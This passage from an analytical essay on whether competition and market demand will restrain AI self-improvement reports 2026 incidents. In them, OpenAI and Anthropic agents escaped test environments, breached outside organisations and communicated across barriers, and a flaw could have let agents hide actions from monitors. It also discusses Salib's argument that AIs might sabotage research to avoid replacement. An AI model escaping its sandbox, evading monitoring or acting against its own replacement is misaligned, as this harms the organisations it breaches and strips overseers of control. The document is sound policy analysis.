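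These figures don't show that buyers would be better off with simpler tools, because they mostly compare having AI with not having it. A firm that gained nothing from an agent might also have gained nothing from a chatbot. A claim from Noeri is more relevant. Its founders helped researchers in microbiology and immunology build a small specialised system that could call on other models and tools. One founder, Yejin Choi, said it did better than GPT-5 on that group's tasks. There has been no independent comparison, but if the result is correct, it supports Eric Drexler's view that buyers can get what they want from specialised services. The system also improves itself, so it wouldn't support the view that buyers will reject self-improvement.

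### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, over decades, with people in charge throughout. They argue that fast progress in inventing new methods doesn't bring equally fast progress in building products with them or in getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and retrain workers.

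Narayanan and Kapoor also gave evidence that buyers often stay with simple tools when mistakes can have serious consequences. They looked at software that makes predictions about people to decide how to treat them, and found that most of it used decades-old statistical methods. They expect this caution to last, partly because regulators demand it and partly because a machine that people can't control makes too many expensive errors to be a good investment. As an example, they pointed to self-driving cars, where Waymo moved cautiously and survived, while Cruise lost its permit after an accident and closed its taxi business.

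Their argument is more careful than the no-demand argument, because it doesn't require every buyer to refuse. If organisations adopt AI slowly and keep people in charge of important decisions, a few reckless buyers will do limited damage. But the argument depends on buyers being able to see the errors and being harmed by them. What happened to Cruise was public, but a bank whose software slowly shifted losses onto other people might not face the same pressure to stop.

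Scott Alexander replied the same year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that AI was already spreading much faster than earlier technologies, because people don't need to rebuild a factory to use it. Doctors and programmers had started consulting chatbots regardless of their employers' official plans. He also thought that AI that could do AI research might improve too quickly for the history of electricity to be a useful guide.

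The laboratories' experience supports part of his reply. In January 2026 the median OpenAI researcher by usage used coding agents only modestly, but by mid-August the median researcher used them every day. A laboratory doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a regulator before it uses its own product. Discovery Loop built its file system, scheduling software and coding tools around automated experiments within days of its launch, so it had few old habits to change. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would limit the laboratories' revenue but wouldn't otherwise prevent them from automating their own research.

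Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. That is true, and it is why OpenAI calls its system an intern. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly accelerates AI research within a few years. The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI might match people at nearly everything, but they agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

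## 2026: whether competitors can hold back

Vernor Vinge thought competition would keep developers from stopping work on superhuman machines while a rival kept going. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after systems they had built acted outside their instructions. Whether this counts against Vinge depends on why they stopped and how soon they started again.

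### Who paid for the break-ins

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four other services that Fortune (2026) did not name. Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported at the end of the month.

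Neither company had asked for this. Step 3 of the no-demand argument assumes that buyers can tell beforehand which systems will pursue goals other than the buyers' own, but here two of the most experienced AI developers couldn't tell that about systems they had built themselves.

Much of the immediate burden fell on Hugging Face, which had to investigate the break-in. Jacobs (2026) reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to help because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to go through more than 17,000 actions instead. Vinge had predicted that competition would favour machines without strict safety rules, and here a customer with a legitimate purpose switched to a less restrictive model.

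Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences. He didn't sue, and he told CNN that his company, which has about 200 staff, had neither the means nor the wish for a long court case, according to the Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). When CNN asked whether OpenAI had agreed to provide the computing power, he said only that the talks were good.

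The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 organisations each spent $50,000 on checking their systems, and that a lawsuit would cost each of them $200,000. None of them would sue, and OpenAI would never have to pay the total of $5 million. It is hard to make a company pay for an externality made up of many small losses.

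One way around this is for somebody else to bring the case. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported at the end of September that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do. The group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

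### A dropped promise and a refusal

The clearest evidence for Vinge's argument came from Anthropic, five months before the break-ins. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

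*Racing to the Precipice* models a similar effect, in which the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. If three companies each have a policy of pausing only when they have a significant lead, and they stay level, all three could follow that policy without ever pausing.

The revision is good evidence of how Anthropic expected competition to affect it, but weaker evidence of what the company would do after a real accident, because six months later it paused some of its training anyway.

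US President Donald Trump also declined to slow down. In late September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said his country couldn't let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

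The second of these views depends heavily on the first. If AI can't take over, falling behind China may be the main thing to fear, and moving fast makes sense. If AI can take over, a Chinese lead would be dangerous for China too, and both governments would have a reason to stop. So his refusal shows how someone who doubts the danger sees a race, whereas Vinge's claim also covered governments that were terrified of AI.

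### Why the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic held back quite different things in 2026, mostly for short periods.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before mid-August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier parts of its reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
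| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. Anthropic described its pause in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.)

Self-interest probably explains most of the pauses. Agents that can escape a test environment can also reach the rest of their owner's machines. When OpenAI later had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, some of them moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A laboratory can't safely hand its research to agents like that. In the two-developer game, a developer holds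 back once its own expected loss exceeds its gain from building, and the break-ins gave OpenAI a reason to raise its estimate of the loss.

The company also accepted a burden that continued after the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that monitors the models as they work. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the system's most serious alarms is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used for the work it monitors.

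A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore run about 20 percent more agents on the same chips. This advantage tests Vinge's claim better than a two-week pause does, because the rival would have it every day. If OpenAI still runs the monitoring after a year of close competition, that will be fairly strong evidence that a developer can remain somewhat cautious under competitive pressure. By December the monitoring system was only a few months old.

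Liability doesn't explain the pauses as easily. Before OpenAI announced the August pause, Delangue had said he wouldn't sue, and the September pause began before news of the law group's case. Fear of future lawsuits may have played a part, particularly once OpenAI knew that its agents had touched many other organisations. But Hugging Face, the best-known victim, had asked for computing power and a full account, which OpenAI could discuss without going to court.

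Reputation mattered more directly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI and its rivals were facing growing scrutiny of their tests on the day OpenAI announced its August pause. Two weeks later, OpenAI was promoting its new model as obedient. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the company's "most aligned model" and described a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident. In 48 percent of cases, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond the target it was allowed to attack, while Astra did so in none.

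This is how a market should work if the no-demand argument is right. Customers who let an agent use their computers want one that keeps to its instructions, so the seller has a reason to provide one. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

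OpenAI released a new model only seven weeks after the news that it had shelved another as too unreliable to sell. the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, at prices 20 percent below those of GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first public model that OpenAI had rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and the company responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

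Keeping a model from customers is also different from not building it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic offered its powerful Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, though it had just added another 150 organisations. Restricting sales this way gives up revenue and probably prevents some misuse. But the company can still use the model for its own research while its rivals can't, so the restriction may even help it in a race.

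The September pause lasted 11 days. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about an eighth of its lead in that time if the rival kept working and nothing else changed. Such a pause shows that a company can stop for urgent repairs despite competition. We can't infer much from it about whether a developer could stop for a year, which is four times as long as that lead.

### Promises between rivals

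OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time in the summer, but each was responding to its own accidents, so the pauses don't necessarily mean the two companies had agreed to hold back. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, after fixing the faults it had found.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something closer to an agreement. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

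It made sense to begin with the evaluators, because a developer can't rely on a rival's public statement that it has stopped. But evaluators can miss things or lack the access to check them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times noted that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

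The year's main joint commitment was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies set at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from entering systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review whether it is complying. The companies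 also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

None of these milestones limits how fast a company may train its models. They could still reduce the pressure to race a little, because a precaution that slows every company equally gives none of them an advantage. OpenAI would lose much less by being careful if all the signatories had to monitor their agents as it does. A Sunday-closing law would have helped the two village shops in the same way, but only if it covered every shop in the village. The companies at the December meeting were SpaceX (which now owns Musk's xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. No Chinese developer attended, and neither did any of the start-ups founded to work on AI self-improvement.

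### What the winner of a race would get

The pauses and the accord are ways for rival developers to restrain themselves without changing their aims. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the rivals are wrong about what they would gain, because superintelligence would absorb power rather than give it to its owner. In his view, an American race against China would only determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". He made this argument in his essay *Keep the Future Human* and developed it in a later paper, *Control Inversion*.

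The chapter *Engineering the future* in *Keep the Future Human* describes what Aguirre would build instead. He worries most about AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy. A program that plays Go brilliantly has only high capability, and an automatic bidder at auctions has only autonomy. Systems with two of the three features are more useful and more dangerous, and he would allow them with great care. He would not allow full artificial general intelligence, which has all three.

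He expects people to lose surprisingly little by this. He writes that physics already has physicists, who would do more with powerful tools. He admits that cures would take longer, which he considers a real loss. But people can still build superintelligence once somebody can guarantee that it is safe, and they may not get a second chance if they build it too early.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much his claim about the prize could change. Suppose a government values superintelligence under its own control at 100, under its rival's control at minus 50, and under nobody's control at minus 200. If nobody builds it, the government gets 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

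| Chance that the builder keeps control | Only this country races | Neither races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 0 | 2.5 | −65 |
| 50% | −50 | 0 | −87.5 | −125 |

With a 90 percent chance of control, a government is better off racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 70 rather than 0 if the rival stays out, and 2.5 rather than minus 65 if the rival races. At 50 percent, it is better off staying out if its rival stays out, but racing if its rival races. Staying out together becomes stable when the chance of control falls below about 67 percent. Persuading both governments that control is unlikely could therefore make a mutual stop stable, although it wouldn't get either of them to stop first.

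Two governments may also disagree about the odds. If one puts the chance of control at 80 percent and the other at 40, the first will race even if the second stays out, and the second will then do better by racing as well. Besides persuasion, Aguirre wants rules and limits on computing to keep the most dangerous systems from being built. His proposal is sensible, but it implies that the racers' real interests won't restrain them unless somebody enforces the rules.

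His tools also have difficulties. He wants developers to back any autonomy with a guarantee that states how often the system will fail and gives reasons to believe the figure. Engineers already do this for aircraft and power stations. But even a failure rate of one in a million tasks would mean ten failures a day for a company whose agents did ten million tasks a day. Mathematical proofs could give stronger guarantees, but today they work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. Aguirre calls extending them to AI "very ambitious".

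He also wrote in 2025, before companies earned as much from agents as they do now. Gwern had argued that customers would prefer software that acts for them. A ban on AI with all three features might now take away products people use every day, so more companies would oppose it than if governments had acted earlier.

### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, assumes that superintelligence will come and wants to decide how fast. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with several companies in several countries moving forward slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, said that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the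 numbers that make up a finished model.

Thomas Larsen, another author, wants the last stretch of development to take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than a single year. If people could still follow and direct progress at that pace, even superintelligence wouldn't bring about a Singularity.

Openness would also weaken the incentive to be first, since a company that published its methods would struggle to keep a secret lead. But it would also help developers who hadn't signed, and it conflicts with what companies want now, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report showed.

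Verification would get harder every year. Suppose a dangerous system would take a million chips to train in 2027. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, as it roughly has recently, the same system would take about 4,100 chips in 2032 and about 150 in 2035. An inspector can find a million chips from the electricity they use, but 150 would fit in a basement. The slowdown would presumably slow efficiency research too, but to prevent this it would have to do so almost everywhere, including in universities.

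A signatory might also cheat. In most long agreements, the threat of retaliation discourages this. In the two-developer game, played once a year, a developer that cheated would get 4 instead of 3 in the year it built, then 2 instead of 3 in every year after its rival found out. A developer that expected to keep playing for years would therefore lose by cheating. But if cheating started an intelligence explosion that gave the developer a decisive lead within months, there might be no later years in which to punish it. Inspectors would have to detect the cheating before then, so they would have less time if AI progress could accelerate faster.

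Even if everybody complies, people will die during the delay whom superintelligence might have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 600 million more deaths. That is 7.5 percent of a population of 8 billion, so on this simple count the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 2 percent will reject the proposal for that reason alone, though anyone who also counts future generations could accept it for a much smaller reduction.

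Axios listed three obstacles to Kokotajlo's recommendations: a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only recently come round to AI safety, and tension with China. Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### Whether machines would build their successors

The no-demand argument is about what people choose. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave a reason to think the machines might decline too. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. (He writes of AIs' fears and wishes, but says these are metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

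Suppose a company trains an AI to make paper clips. It earns its rewards by bending wire, so it comes to value bending more than paper clips. The AI then builds a stronger successor and trains it with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. By the first AI's standards, the successor is a failure, and it competes with the first AI for steel. The first AI can't copy its goal into the successor because nobody, including the AI, can find that goal among the billions of numbers that training produced. Even an exact copy could be a rival if the first AI's goal is to do the bending itself.

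So a cautious AI would wait to improve itself until it could reliably pass on its goals, which is the same alignment problem that human researchers face. Salib argued that most AIs capable of self-improvement would be cautious, because seeing the danger is easier than improving AI, and improving AI is easier than aligning it. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off around human ability, at least if the AIs had any say in it. He added that if alignment proved easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too.

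He also thought AIs might be better than people at avoiding a race. They could show one another their code, or predict one another's choices because they were copies. The first AIs would have few others to coordinate with. They might also sabotage human research, partly because people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive.

The most important limit of Salib's argument, which he recognised himself, is that it covers only AIs that pursue goals of their own. People could still use obedient systems to improve AI, and most of the known self-improvement in 2026 is closer to that. People supervise the research that Claude leads at Anthropic, and nobody has to consult Claude's interests before starting the next model.

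Even an AI with its own goals might risk building an improved successor. Suppose the AI can now achieve 10 percent of what it wants. A successor could achieve 90 percent, but has only a 30 percent chance of sharing the AI's goals, and if it doesn't share them, the AI achieves nothing. Building the successor would then achieve 27 percent on average, compared with 10 percent from waiting. With these figures, building is better whenever the chance of shared goals exceeds about 11 percent. An AI that people control closely achieves little of what it wants, so it has less to lose from a gamble.

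If the laboratory is going to train a successor anyway, the AI can't preserve its present position by refusing to help. It can only choose whether to help shape the successor. Salib's point about old models could therefore give the AI a reason to take part, in the hope of passing on at least some of its goals.

There is some evidence that AIs can coordinate. The Tribune reported that in OpenAI's tests in September, agents found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. But those agents were trying to get out, and exchanging messages is far less than agreeing to stop AI research. A laboratory could also weaken such an agreement simply by testing several models. If one of twenty candidates worked unusually slowly on its own successor, the laboratory would use one of the other nineteen.
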